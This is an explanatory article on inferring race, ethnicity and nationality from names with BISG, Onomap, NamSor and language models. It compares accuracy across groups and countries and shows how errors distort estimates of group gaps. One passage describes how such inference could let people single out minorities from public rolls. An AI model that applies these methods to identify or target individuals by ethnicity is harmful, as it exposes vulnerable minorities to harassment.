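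Asking a language model about names costs little. Dasanaike used Gemini's labels for 1,200 Florida voters to train a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, which can run on an ordinary computer. The smaller model classified 79.7% of 300 other voters correctly, against 76.2% for BISG. Dasanaike advises researchers to check a sample by hand or compare the totals with known figures before using such labels. Both checks are hardest where nobody has recorded people's ethnicity, which is where the methods would be most useful. Someone labelling a sample by hand would then also be guessing from the names.

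The same tools can help people who want to single out a minority. Minorities have some protection in a country that does not record ethnicity, because officials have no ready list of them, but names are often public and can be used to infer ethnicity. Dasanaike collected electoral rolls from five countries through election commission websites and online archives. AlNuaimi and colleagues used language models to infer the nationality, ethnicity, gender and age of the 117,232 people on Hong Kong's public register of finance professionals, and said they would release the labels. Chasalow and colleagues withheld the Lebanese roll because it records the sect of named people, but their method could still help someone with a list of names and addresses reconstruct much of that information.

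A company that runs a language model on its own servers can refuse such requests, but it cannot stop people from using a model they have downloaded. Someone who wants to harass a minority also doesn't need calibrated probabilities, because they can use only the names the model classifies with the most confidence.

Armenian Orthodox voters, whose sect Gemini identified best, made up one in seven of Dasanaike's sample but only 2.4% of the Lebanese electorate. If Gemini found nearly all of them across the electorate but also gave that label to 1% of everyone else, about three in ten people on the resulting list would belong to another sect.

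## Accuracy across racial and ethnic groups in the United States

Name-based classifiers are easier to check in the United States than in most countries, because millions of voters, borrowers and survey respondents there have stated their own race. A sound test compares the classifier's output with those answers, uses people who resemble the target population, and reports errors separately for each group.

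Many evaluations have used human guesses as the right answers instead. Lockhart and colleagues object that this ignores the difference between how others see people and how people see themselves. Someone who reads only a name also relies on much the same clues as the software, so the two can agree and both be wrong. If both label a Filipino named Garcia Hispanic, for example, the evaluation counts the classifier as correct.

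Even observers who have more information than a name make many mistakes. *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards* compares observer-recorded race with self-reported race for 966,152 veterans. Observers correctly identified 97.6% of White veterans and 94.0% of Black veterans, but only 35.3% of Asians and Pacific Islanders and 31.8% of American Indians. Florida hospital records gave the right category for only 28.2% of American Indian mothers, according to *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data*.

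### The survey of scholars

Lockhart and colleagues emailed 139,882 people who had published articles in sociology, economics and communication, and 19,924 (14%) took part. The researchers ran four tools on the names these participants had published under. Two were ethnicolr models, one trained on Florida voters and the other on North Carolina voters. The other two were wru, the standard software for BISG, which was run without addresses, and predictrace, which uses government data on first names and surnames.

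Overall accuracy ranged from 47% for the worst tool to 86% for the best, predictrace. About 70% of the respondents described themselves as White, so labelling everyone White would have been about 70% accurate, well above the worst tool.

These figures are based on generous scoring. Respondents could choose several categories, and the researchers counted a prediction as correct if it matched any of them. Predictrace makes separate predictions from the first name and the surname, and the researchers counted it as correct if either matched. This gave it two chances with some people, which may explain part of its lead. The researchers also left out anyone for whom a tool returned no prediction.

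Overall, predictrace misclassified only 14% of respondents, because most were White. It misclassified fewer than 10% of White, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese respondents, but between 55% and 80% of respondents in each of four groups: Black, Middle Eastern or North African, Filipino, and those who described themselves as "other".

The causes probably differ from group to group. American name tables have no Middle Eastern category, so predictrace could not correctly classify an Egyptian who identified as Middle Eastern. Many Filipinos have Spanish surnames, and many Black Americans have the same names as White Americans. The survey also included authors working outside the United States, and American name data may not represent the names of Black scholars in Africa or Europe well. The Filipino error rate is less certain than the others because only 73 Filipinos took part.

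### Parents' education

Predictrace's errors also varied with parents' education. Among Black respondents, it misclassified more of those who had a parent with a PhD than of those whose parents had not attended college. The pattern was reversed among Indian respondents.

The paper's results section gives these directions, but its introduction and discussion give the opposite ones. The results section is more likely to be right, because *What's in a Name?*, the researchers' summary, says that the software misclassified 80% of Black people from highly educated families. Given the effect size in the paper, the misclassification rate for Black respondents whose parents had not attended college would be about 59%.

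One possible explanation is that highly educated Black parents are less likely to choose distinctively Black names. For Indians, the reason may be that American reference tables cover the surnames of educated Indian families better than those of others, since Indian immigrants to the United States are unusually well educated.

Neither difference is certain, because both have p-values of about 0.016 and the researchers compared so many pairs of groups that a few such results would appear by chance. If the differences are real, they make errors harder to correct. Lockhart and colleagues criticise an earlier correction that assumes software mislabels all Black people at the same rate. That correction would get the total number of Black authors about right but would still undercount those with highly educated parents.

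### Changes of surname

Lockhart and colleagues found that more of the misclassified women than of the misclassified men had published under different surnames. This is only weak evidence that marriage causes errors. Women change their surnames more often than men, so the same would probably be true of people whom the software classified correctly. Overall, predictrace misclassified men and women at about the same rate.

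Argyle and Barber (2024) provide better evidence in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, which tested BISG on voters in Florida and North Carolina. Their supplement reports that BISG misclassified 54% of Asian women compared with 39% of Asian men, and 17% of Hispanic women compared with 11% of Hispanic men. Asian and Hispanic women were the most likely to marry someone of another race, at 36% and 28% in the 2017 figures they cite. Hispanic men did so nearly as often (26%), but men seldom change their surnames. The gap between Hispanic women and men is therefore more likely to come from women changing their surnames at marriage than from other differences between people who marry outside their group and those who don't.

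BISG was slightly more accurate for Black women voters than for Black men. Black women were among the least likely to marry someone of another race. Black and White Americans also share many common surnames, so changing from one to another at marriage often makes little difference to the prediction.

### Black voters in wealthy neighbourhoods

In their main test, Argyle and Barber gave BISG each voter's surname, census tract and party registration. The table shows the percentage of each group that BISG misclassified in 2018, followed by the results of a correction they propose.

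| Misclassified, % | BISG, Florida | Corrected, Florida | BISG, North Carolina | Corrected, North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 6.7 | 8.2 | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| Black | 33.5 | 23.1 | 34.1 | 27.1 |
| Hispanic | 15.1 | 14.1 | 23.7 | 22.6 |
| Asian | 47.5 | 47.6 | 34.0 | 34.8 |
| Other | 99.7 | 94.9 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| All voters | 15.1 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 14.8 |

Most users do not know people's party. Without it, BISG misclassified 43.5% of Black voters in Florida instead of 33.5%.

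Argyle and Barber consider BISG very good at not assigning people to minorities by mistake. In North Carolina, for example, it labelled only 0.8% of non-Asian voters as Asian. But there were about 76 non-Asian voters for every Asian one, so about half of the voters it labelled Asian were not Asian.

BISG's error rate for Black voters rose steeply with neighbourhood income. It misclassified about half of Black voters in tracts with a median income of $50,000 to $60,000, and nearly all of those in the wealthiest tracts. For White voters the pattern was the reverse, with the most errors in the poorest tracts. The rate for Hispanic voters rose more gently with income, while the rate for Asian voters was about 50% at all income levels. When Argyle and Barber combined all the groups, the error rate hardly varied with income, because the opposite trends for Black and White voters largely cancelled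 out.

As in the invented example of two tracts, the cause is that BISG tends to misclassify people who live mostly among other groups. In tracts where fewer than 20% of residents were of a given race, it often misclassified more than 65% of the voters of that race.

The errors for Black voters followed a similar pattern for education, home ownership and campaign donations. Argyle and Barber write in their abstract that BISG is most likely to label minorities White in "politically active areas", but for Black voters this depends on how political activity is measured. Errors were more common where people donated more, but had no significant relationship with how likely a Black voter was to vote.

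These errors can distort comparisons between groups. In North Carolina, the median income of the tracts where Black voters lived was $48,435 based on self-reported race but $41,193 based on BISG. Black turnout in 2016 was 58.6%, but the BISG estimate was 38.7%. The turnout error is so large partly because Argyle and Barber divided the number of voters classified as Black by the census count of eligible Black citizens, so Black voters whom BISG labelled White were missing from the numerator but still counted in the denominator.

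### The proposed correction

Argyle and Barber correct the predictions with a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. Each tree splits voters into ever smaller groups by criteria such as whether a voter is a Democrat or lives in a tract with a median income above $60,000. The inputs are the five BISG probabilities; the voter's party, sex, age, donations and estimated probability of voting; and the neighbourhood's income, education, home ownership and racial make-up.

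The model was trained on about 8 million Florida voters, then tested on other Florida voters and on the whole North Carolina voter file. To keep it from favouring the largest group, Asian voters were given more than four times the weight of White voters in training, and Black voters almost twice the weight of White voters.

The correction mainly improved accuracy for Black voters. It reduced their error rate by 10 percentage points in Florida and 7 in North Carolina, while the rate for White voters rose by about 1.5 points in both states. In tracts with median incomes of $80,000 to $100,000, it removed nearly half of the errors for Black voters. It also raised the estimate of Black turnout in North Carolina to 55.5%, much closer to the true figure.

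The correction barely improved the estimates for the other groups and made some worse. Hispanic turnout in North Carolina was 29.9%, but BISG estimated it at 38.1% and the corrected model at 39.7%.

The model uses income and voting to predict race, which also limits its use in research on how race relates to either.

Dasanaike and Imai instead attribute much of the relationship between income and errors to surnames missing from the census table, for which BISG can use only the address. When they used full names to predict the race of voters with these surnames, the relationship became much weaker.

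Unlisted surnames cannot explain most of BISG's errors for Black voters. Only about 8% of the Black voters in the data had unlisted surnames, but BISG misclassifies a third or more of all Black voters. Most of the errors must therefore involve listed surnames, such as Johnson, that many White people also have.

A language model depends less on the address than BISG does. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026), replacing BISG with a language model nearly halved the relationship between neighbourhood income and errors for Black voters in North Carolina, Alabama and South Carolina. It did not weaken the relationship for Hispanic voters, because those with White-sounding names tend to live in wealthier neighbourhoods, so the names themselves cause part of the bias.

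### American Indians, Pacific Islanders and multiracial people

BISG missed more than 99% of the voters in Argyle and Barber's "Other" category. This category combines several small groups, so the result does not show how BISG performs for American Indians or multiracial people separately. Many tests also merge Pacific Islanders with Asians, so good results for Chinese or Vietnamese people can hide poor ones for Samoans.

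A hard classifier will rarely choose a very small group. American Indians and Alaska Natives make up 0.7% of the population under the census categories. Even if a surname were 20 times as common in this group as among everyone else, a person with that surname would have only a 12% chance of belonging to it.

Averaging the probabilities avoids this problem, but the estimates can still be poor. Dasanaike and Imai compared BISG's estimate of the American Indian share of each tract's voters with the true share. The average error was 0.7 percentage points in North Carolina and 0.5 in Florida. These errors are low only because the group is so small. American Indians made up about 0.3% of the Florida voters, so estimating zero in every tract would probably have been more accurate. Using full names did not reduce the error in either state.

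Researchers sometimes leave American Indian and multiracial people out of their results. *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers’ compensation claims rates* omits both groups because earlier studies had found BISG less reliable for them.

*Trends in medical debt in the United States* describes BISG as most reliable for White, Black, Hispanic, and Asian or Pacific Islander people, with concordance statistics of 0.93 to 0.95. A concordance of 0.93 for Black borrowers means that a randomly chosen Black borrower has a 93% chance of getting a higher probability of being Black than a randomly chosen borrower from another group. The study assigned each borrower to the most probable group, but concordance does not measure how often those assignments are correct.

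*The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study of 24 states and Puerto Rico in which existing datasets misclassified over 80% of people who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native. Some of those datasets had inferred race with algorithms, but others had obtained it in other ways, so the figure does not isolate the effect of names.

Many people in these groups also belong to more than one racial or ethnic group. *Misracialization of Indigenous people in population health and mortality studies* points out that American Indians are more likely than members of other groups to be multiracial, so faulty rules for assigning each person a single race affect them most.

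Rules that assign each person a single category fit Hawaii especially badly. In a survey at a Honolulu hospital, reported in *Differences in COVID-19 Hospitalizations by Self-Reported Race and Ethnicity*, 44% of the 847 participants gave more than one race or ethnicity. Those who did gave 3.1 on average, so a classifier that found one correct category for each of them would still miss most of what they reported. Native Hawaiians were the most likely to be multiracial.

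Adding a category for "two or more races" does not solve the problem. Someone with Hawaiian and Chinese parents and someone with Black and White parents would both belong to it, but there is no reason to expect them to have similar names.

### Which errors better data can remove

Some errors come from gaps in the reference data. A longer surname table, a list of first names, a Middle Eastern category, or reference data that more closely matches the target population would remove some of them.

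As with the surname Lee, other errors would remain even if the classifier had perfect data and knew each person's full name and county. Suppose a county has 100 residents named Michael Johnson, 60 White and 40 Black. Perfect data would give each of them a 40% probability of being Black, but a classifier that assigns each person to the most likely group would label all 100 White and be wrong about 40.

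Both kinds of error affect the labels that political campaigns buy. In *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction*, Dong, Schein and colleagues (2025) examined the voter file of TargetSmart, a commercial vendor that usually assigns each voter to the most probable group. In North Carolina, its labels put the Black share of voters 28.2% below the self-reported share. Of this shortfall, 16.3 points came from probabilities that were too low on average, which better data could correct, and 11.9 points came from choosing the most probable group. Dong and colleagues prove that this choice can undercount minorities even when the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, as in the example of Michael Johnson.

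### How close accuracy is to its limit

Lockhart and colleagues argued in 2023 that the best tools were approaching a limit set by the information in names, which more reference data or better models could not overcome. Dasanaike's 2026 results test this claim. The table shows accuracy on samples of 2,000 voters from each state. The language models received full names and counties and used as little step-by-step reasoning as their settings allowed.

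| Accuracy, % | Florida | North Carolina | Alabama | South Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BISG, surname only | 67.4 | 69.5 | 64.6 | 62.8 |
| BISG with first and middle names | 77.8 | 79.9 | 75.2 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 80.2 | 80.0 | 74.6 | 73.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7 | 79.7 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.2 | 80.3 | 76.0 | 75.0 |

Adding first and middle names to BISG improved its accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points in every state. Standard BISG was therefore well below the accuracy that names make possible. This improvement does not refute Lockhart and colleagues' findings, because some of their tools already used first names.

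Comparing models that have the same information is a stronger test. Gemini 3.8 Flash was more accurate than BISG with full names in all four states, but by less than a percentage point in North Carolina and Alabama. On Dasanaike's larger samples of 10,000 voters, the older Gemini 3.0 Flash had a wider lead, with 83.8% against 78.0% in Florida and 83.5% against 78.4% in North Carolina, mostly because it identified more of the Black and Asian voters. More step-by-step reasoning raises this model's accuracy by about two percentage points, which might explain part of the difference between the two tests.

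Further tests make it even less likely that the language models were reproducing voter records from their training data. The models also outperformed standard BISG in Alabama and South Carolina, which have never posted their voter files publicly. They remained accurate for voters who registered after the models' training ended and for invented names.

The 2023 claim was therefore premature, at least for Black and Asian Americans, but there are signs that classifiers that use only a person's full name and county may now be near their maximum accuracy. The six best models in Florida came from different companies, yet all scored between 80.2% and 81.2%. Newer models are not reliably better, and GPT-6 Luna was less accurate than the much older GPT-4o in all four states. However, the models may make the same avoidable mistakes because they were trained on similar texts, in which case better training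 could still help.

Dasanaike and Imai's results suggest that further gains in accuracy will be uneven. Their full-name model improved predictions for voters with listed surnames, but much less than for those with unlisted ones.

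## Accuracy across countries and naming traditions

Outside the United States, few public records pair names with self-reported ethnicity, so testers often use nationality instead, even though names usually indicate ancestry better than citizenship. *Equal accuracy for Andrew and Abubakar* (Hafner, Peifer and Hafner, 2023) uses nationality to audit three classifiers: Ethnicity Estimator, NamePrism and ethnicolr's Wikipedia model.

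### An audit of three classifiers

The names came from Companies House, the British register of companies, which lists the nationality, title and date of birth of 7.3 million company officers. Hafner and colleagues matched nationalities to each classifier's groups, counting Nigerians, Zambians and South Africans as African, for example. They then drew equal numbers of names from each group and measured recall. Ethnicity Estimator returns only totals, not results for individuals. It requires at least 100 distinct names and adds a little noise to the totals, according to *Ethnicity Estimator*, a page by GeoDS, which hosts the software. Hafner and colleagues therefore had to upload the names one group at a time and count how many the software assigned to that group.

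All three classifiers did badly on African names, with recall between 33% and 38%. Recall for British and other English-speaking nationalities was between 64% and 80%, but it was not consistently higher for richer countries. Ethnicity Estimator identified 95% of Chinese officers, and NamePrism identified 90% of both East Asians and South Asians, while ethnicolr identified only 27% of French officers and 18% of Germans and Austrians. NamePrism also assigned too many people to its Anglo-American group, and two thirds of those it put there belonged to other groups.

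Recall was higher for men than for women in more than two thirds of the 31 groups. Ethnicolr had the largest gap, identifying 70% of British men and 48% of British women. In 21 groups, recall was higher for people over 55 than for people under 35. NamePrism's recall for Scandinavians differed by 24 percentage points between these age groups.

Hafner and colleagues attribute the gaps to naming customs and to the mix of names in the training data. For example, only 17% of Wikipedia biographies are about women, and young Europeans more often have English or international first names than their grandparents do. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them directly, and some results do not fit. Ethnicolr identified 60% of Indian women and 47% of Indian men, even though it was trained on Wikipedia.

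To address this, they trained a new classifier, N2E, on 69,836 Companies House names from each of eight groups. They created more names by swapping first names and surnames between people in the same group. N2E raised recall for Africans to 77%. On average, a group's recall differed from the classifier's mean recall by 8 percentage points for N2E, 16 for NamePrism and ethnicolr, and 23 for Ethnicity Estimator. Recall still differed by age. Among people with English-speaking nationalities, it was 64% for those under 35 and 82% for those over 55.

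N2E had an advantage in this comparison because its training and test names came from the same register, with the same labels. For example, the audit counts a White South African named Pieter van der Merwe as African, and N2E can learn to label Afrikaans names that way. Ethnicity Estimator predicts census ethnic groups, so it would be right to label him White, but the audit counts this as an error.

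### Comparing the names with people's own answers

In *Ethnicity estimation using family naming practices*, Kandt and Longley (2018) used better labels, the ethnic groups people had chosen in the 2011 census of England and Wales. Staff at Britain's statistics office ran the researchers' classifiers on the census and compared the results with these labels. Kandt and Longley first tested Onomap, an older classifier from University College London. Its developers had grouped names that often occur together in electoral registers and telephone directories, then labelled the groups by origin. Mateos (2008) describes a version with over a million names in 185 types. Kandt and Longley then used the census to build Ethnicity Estimator.

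| Recall, % | Onomap, census | Ethnicity Estimator, census | Ethnicity Estimator, Companies House |
|---|---|---|---|
| White British | 90 | 95 | 68 |
| White Irish | 47 | 22 | 21 |
| Other White | 59 | 65 | 50 |
| Indian | 64 | 81 | about 69 |
| Pakistani | 76 | 90 | 80 |
| Bangladeshi | 56 | 61 | about 59 |
| Chinese | 79 | 78 | 95 |
| Other Asian | 24 | 35 | 28 |
| Black African | 40 | 53 | 37 |
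| Black Caribbean | 3 | 16 | 16 |

The census figures for Ethnicity Estimator may be slightly too high, because its name tables came from the same census. But the large difference for the British group is probably because the census test uses self-identified ethnicity and the audit uses citizenship. If a British citizen named Patel identifies as Indian, the prediction "Indian" is counted as correct in the census test but as an error in the audit. The difference is reversed for the Chinese group, perhaps because Chinese citizens are mostly recent arrivals, while many people who identify as Chinese in the census grew up in Britain and have English first names.

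Black Caribbean people are the hardest group to identify because so many have ordinary British names. Kandt and Longley give the example of Shernette Aaron. Of people with the surname Aaron, 81% are White British and 6% are Black Caribbean. Of people with the first name Shernette, 7% are White British and 84% are Black Caribbean. Ethnicity Estimator averages the figures for the two names, which gives 44% for White British and 45% for Black Caribbean, so it classifies the full name as Black Caribbean by a margin of one percentage point.

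Few Caribbean first names are as distinctive as Shernette, and the first version of the classifier identified fewer than 4% of Black Caribbean people. Kandt and Longley then divided all the White British percentages by nine. This raised recall to 16% for Black Caribbean people and from almost zero to 22% for White Irish people, but lowered it from 99.5% to 95% for White British people. As a result, the classifier misclassified roughly 1.9 million more White British people, over three times the number of Black Caribbean people in the data. Kandt and Longley did not report precision, so it is unclear which groups these errors affected most.

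The census also provides unusually good evidence of how marriage affects accuracy. Onomap was about equally accurate for single men and single women in most groups, but less accurate for married women than for married men, especially among Irish, Other White and Chinese people. The gap persisted among divorced and widowed women but did not appear among the White British, who mostly marry each other. Its size depends on local custom, as many Chinese women keep their surnames when they marry. *Outcomes following percutaneous coronary intervention and coronary artery bypass grafting surgery*, a Canadian study, cites a Chinese surname list that identified 73.2% of married Chinese women and 76.7% of those who had never married.

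Onomap was right about half the time for people under 20 and 80% of the time for the oldest. It did worse with young people because its name dictionary covered only people who were at least 17 in 2007. Using age as an additional input did not help.

### Shared languages and colonial surnames

Spanish and Portuguese names are hard to match to a single country. Sebo (2023), in *How well does NamSor perform in predicting the country of origin*, tested NamSor, a commercial classifier, on 88,699 authors of medical papers. Sebo treated the country of each author's institution as the correct answer. To reduce the number of authors this would mislabel, Sebo chose 22 countries where migrants made up less than 2.5% of the population. NamSor chose the wrong country for 27.3% of authors. Among authors with Spanish or Portuguese names at institutions in Mexico, Cuba and Brazil, it assigned most to Spain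 or Portugal. When Sebo merged Spain with Spanish-speaking America and Portugal with Brazil, the error rate fell to 19.7%.

Language models have the same difficulty. AlNuaimi and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4o gave the right nationality for 85% of the people it classified as Asian or Pacific Islander, but only 56% of those it classified as Hispanic. Some of these errors were in the Wikipedia labels, such as one that listed the Venezuelan sprinter Horacio Esteves as American.

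Arabic names are also easier to assign to a region than to a country. N2E identified 93% of Arab nationals when the task was only to label them as Arab, whereas NamePrism, which has a separate group for the Maghreb, did very poorly on that group. Names of Arabic origin are common among Muslims in South Asia. This may be why Onomap identified about three quarters of Indians in the West Midlands, where many are Sikhs named Singh or Kaur, but fewer than half in the North West, where many are Muslims.

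Some colonial surnames still indicate origin. In Suriname, a former Dutch colony, enslavers chose surnames for the people they had to free in 1863. Many enslavers made up Dutch-sounding names, such as Liesdek, or rearranged real words, such as Amsterdam, which became Madretsma. Origin is easier to recognise from these names than from the ordinary British surnames of many Caribbean families or the Spanish surnames of Filipinos.

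For *The socio-colonial history of Surinamese surnames applied to a validated surname list* (Brewster, Ishwardat and colleagues, 2024), researchers and volunteers of Surinamese descent classified all 71,529 surnames in Suriname's population register. Among people known to be of Surinamese origin, the resulting list identified 97.3% of those with African ancestry. When Surinamese origin was not known, the list did not always distinguish them from Dutch people of European ancestry.

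### Patronymics, single names and alphabets

Most classifiers are built for names with an inherited surname, but many naming traditions don't use one. In Iceland, for example, Jón's son has the last name Jónsson and his daughter has the last name Jónsdóttir. Hafner and colleagues suspected that such naming systems affect accuracy differently for men and women, but they could not test this because no classifier grouped the countries that use these systems separately.

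In Java, people traditionally had a single name that they did not pass on to their children. Kandt and Longley's results suggest that a missing surname would reduce accuracy more for some groups than others. Without surnames, Ethnicity Estimator became much less accurate for Chinese, Other Asian and Black African people, but for Indians, Pakistanis and Bangladeshis, first names were about as informative as surnames. Onomap was less accurate for women than for men, and Bangladeshis were the main exception. This is probably because many Bangladeshi women have a last name such as Begum or Khatun, which they do not take from a husband.

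Conversion to the Latin alphabet gives different Chinese names the same spelling. In the academic data behind *NameBERT*, about 17,000 names appear in more than one country. Roughly 45% of them are Chinese, and the next largest group, French, makes up 6.4%. Migration accounts for some of this overlap, but conversion must also contribute, especially where authors give only an initial.

Conversion can also add information, because countries spell the same name differently. The surname spelled Zhang in mainland China became Tjon in Suriname, where an immigrant father's whole name could become the family surname, as in Tjon Sie Fat. The Surinamese surname Oemrawsingh combines two Indian names, Umrao (in Dutch spelling) and Singh. In a test by Brewster and colleagues, their list identified everyone of South Asian ancestry and correctly excluded 99.8% of everyone else. A classifier based only on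 Indian spellings would probably have missed many of the people of South Asian ancestry.

### Borders and emigrants' descendants

Sebo's results for India show the effect of national borders that divide a region with shared names. NamSor classified 80.3% of authors at Indian institutions as ethnically Indian but placed only 63.5% in India, presumably assigning many of the others to neighbouring countries. For Poland, where the language and the border match more closely, the figures were 89.3% and 91.2%.

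Sebo counted "Portuguese" as the correct ethnicity for authors in Brazil, but NamSor assigned it to only 63.3% of them. Migrants make up 0.5% of Brazil's population, but that figure excludes the descendants of earlier immigrants. Brazilians whose great-grandparents came from Italy or Japan often have Italian or Japanese surnames. Choosing countries with few migrants therefore does not guarantee that names match nationalities.

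The same process explains why White Irish people are so hard to identify in England. Many people with Irish surnames come from families that have lived there for generations, and call themselves White British. Whether someone named Murphy ticks "Irish" depends on family history and identity, which the surname does not show.

Users can discard names that a classifier is unsure about, but this removes more people from some countries than from others. When Sebo kept only results to which NamSor gave a probability of at least 50%, its error rate for countries fell from 27.3% to 19.5%, but this removed 37% of the authors in India and only 5% of those in Japan. A study that compared the two countries after this filtering would undercount Indian researchers. Sebo's overall error rates are also low partly because a fifth of the authors were in Poland, where NamSor did best.

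### From regions to countries

Merging similar countries into groups removes a classifier's errors between them, so the drop in the error rate shows how common those errors were. NamSor's error rate fell from 27.3% for single countries to 6.3% when Sebo merged them into three regions: Asia, Africa, and Europe combined with America and Oceania. In *NameBERT*'s test of GPT-5, merging 99 countries into 39 groups removed about 40% of the errors.

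NameBERT was about as accurate on Wikipedia names as on academic names when it sorted them into 12 or 39 groups, but almost 15 points less accurate on Wikipedia names when it predicted single countries. This may be partly because labels taken from work addresses and from Wikipedia agree less often on country than on region. Results for regions are therefore more likely to hold when a user applies a classifier to a new population.

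Fine categories reduce accuracy most for small countries. On academic names that GPT-4o had approved, NameBERT correctly classified 69.9% of people from countries with at least 6,000 names in the data, but only 48.2% of people from the other countries. But more names for a country do not help much if its neighbours use the same names.

A narrow category can also be easier to predict if it matches a language. In Hafner and colleagues' audit, Ethnicolr identified 85% of Japanese officers but only 44% of officers in its broader East Asian group.

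The best early result for single countries came from AlNuaimi and colleagues, who tested GPT-4o on 166 nationalities and found that it got 76% right. In *NameBERT*'s later test, GPT-4o scored 54.4% and GPT-5 about four points higher, although there were only 99 countries to choose from. The earlier test was easier in other ways, because its names came from Wikipedia, which GPT-4o had probably seen in training, and 27% of the people were American. The later test used at most 50 academic authors per country, so a model gained little from recognising the largest nationalities.

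### British tools in health records

Health researchers were testing name-based classifiers long before these models existed. They usually report sensitivity (another word for recall) and specificity. *A review of name-based ethnicity classification methods* (2007), by Pablo Mateos, compared 13 studies, in which sensitivity ranged from 67% to 95% and specificity from 80% to 100%. Most of those classifiers covered only a few large groups, and Mateos called for new ones covering every group in a society. Onomap attempted this, and its results showed which groups are hard to identify from names.

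In *Use of name recognition software, census data and multiple imputation* (2012), Ryan, Vernon and colleagues tested Onomap on cancer patients in the West Midlands whose hospital records gave their ethnicity. They also tested Nam Pehchan, which detects only South Asian names.

| % | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onomap, White | 99.8 | 51.5 | 98.0 |
| Onomap, Black | 4.4 | 99.9 | 70.8 |
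| Onomap, Chinese or other | 0.0 | 100.0 | – |
| Onomap, South Asian | 82.1 | 99.9 | 92.9 |
| Nam Pehchan, South Asian | 71.1 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| Both tools, South Asian | 90.5 | 99.9 | 93.3 |

Onomap labelled about half of the minority patients as White, but its precision for White patients was 98% because 96% of all patients were White. Using the two tools together worked well for South Asian patients, but Onomap missed more than 95% of Black patients.

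The zero for Chinese cancer patients is suspicious because Onomap identified 79% of Chinese people in the census. It may reflect a mistake in matching Onomap's categories to the hospital's rather than a lack of information in the names.

Results for Black patients vary widely between studies. *Changing socio-economic and ethnic disparities in influenza/A/H1N1 infection* cites a validation in Scotland in which Onomap's sensitivity was about a quarter for Black groups and over three quarters for others. One possible reason is that Onomap identified 40% of Black Africans but only 3% of Black Caribbeans in census data. Its sensitivity for Black people as a whole therefore depends on how many have Caribbean origins, so researchers cannot safely apply a figure from one region to another.

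When a group is small, small differences in specificity can greatly affect precision. The Canadian study of heart patients cites an earlier validation of Nam Pehchan with a sensitivity of 90.5% and a specificity of 99.4%, but a precision of only 63.2%. Suppose 180 of 10,000 patients are South Asian. With that sensitivity, the program would find 163 of them. If its specificity were 99.9%, it would also wrongly label about 10 other patients South Asian, and its precision would be 94%. With a specificity of 99.4%, it would wrongly label about 59, and its precision would fall to 73%.

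Addresses helped less than American results with BISG might suggest. Ryan and colleagues identified 7.4% of South Asian patients and 2.3% of Black patients using only the ethnic make-up of areas of about 1,500 people, because few areas had a majority from either group. A model that combined names, areas and medical details raised sensitivity to 94.7% for South Asian patients, but only to 20.4% for Black patients. Ryan and colleagues concluded that reliable cancer statistics by ethnic group would require hospitals to record ethnicity more completely.

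## From individual predictions to estimates about groups

Many users of name-based classifiers want to know how large a group is, or how its members fare compared with other people, and do not need to know any one person's race. They can sometimes estimate both accurately even with a classifier that is often wrong about individuals.

Group size is the easier of the two to estimate, because calibrated probabilities add up to the right total. In the Florida test by Chasalow and colleagues, hard labels from BISG overstated the White share of the electorate, and they understated the Black share by 2.2 percentage points. Averaging the probabilities instead cut the error for the Black share to 0.8 points and the average error across five groups from 2.3 points to 1.0.

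Comparing outcomes is harder, because it also matters which people the classifier gets wrong.

### How mislabelling shrinks a gap

Suppose a lender turns down 20% of applicants from one group and 10% from another, so the true gap is 10 points. An auditor has only names and uses a classifier. Of the people it labels as the first group, 25% belong to the second, and of those it labels as the second group, 15% belong to the first. If the lender treats the mislabelled people like the rest of their real group, the auditor will find these denial rates:

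First label: 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 10% = 17.5%
Second label: 0.85 × 10% + 0.15 × 20% = 11.5%

The measured gap is 6 points. Chasalow and colleagues derive the general formula for two groups in one place, which can be written as

measured gap = true gap × (1 − *m*₁ − *m*₂)

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the shares of people given each label who belong to the other group, which equal one minus each label's precision. In the example, the measured gap is 10 × (1 − 0.25 − 0.15) = 6, so the auditor correctly finds which group fares worse but understates the gap. An auditor who knew *m*₁ and *m*₂ could divide 6 by 0.6 to recover the true gap of 10.

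The formula holds only if the outcome does not depend on the name among people of the same group in the same place. Within one place, BISG's label depends only on the name, so this condition ensures that mislabelled people have the same denial rate as the rest of their group. The condition fails if loan officers react to names. Suppose they deny 20% of applicants whose names the classifier associates with the first group and 10% of everyone else, whatever their actual group. The labels would then show a gap of 10 percentage points, but the gap between the actual groups would be smaller.

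### When hard labels exaggerate a gap

Comparisons across several places can go wrong in the opposite direction. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. Each neighbourhood has 100 applicants. Group A accounts for 70 in the rich neighbourhood and 30 in the poor one, and the rest belong to group B. The lender therefore approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 40 points.

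If a classifier uses only the neighbourhood, it labels everyone in the rich one A and everyone in the poor one B. Everyone in the rich neighbourhood was approved and no one in the poor one was, so the estimated approval rates are 100% for A and 0% for B, a gap of 100 points. The mislabelled applicants have the same results as their neighbours, not the rest of their group. Counting the approved B applicants as A therefore removes every approval from group B's record.

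In a second example, the lender favours group B in both neighbourhoods.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rich neighbourhood | 70 applicants, 70% approved | 30 applicants, 80% approved |
| Poor neighbourhood | 30 applicants, 20% approved | 70 applicants, 30% approved |
| True approval rate | 55% | 45% |
| Approval rate by label | 73% | 27% |

Most of group B lives in the poor neighbourhood, so the true gap is 10 points, but the labels show a gap of 46. BISG should usually exaggerate the gap less, since surnames help it tell neighbours apart. But it relies heavily on the address when a surname is common among both Black and White people.

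### Thresholds

Some auditors try to avoid mislabelling by classifying only people whose predicted probability of belonging to a group exceeds a threshold, such as 80%, and dropping everyone else. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but the people kept may not be typical of their group.

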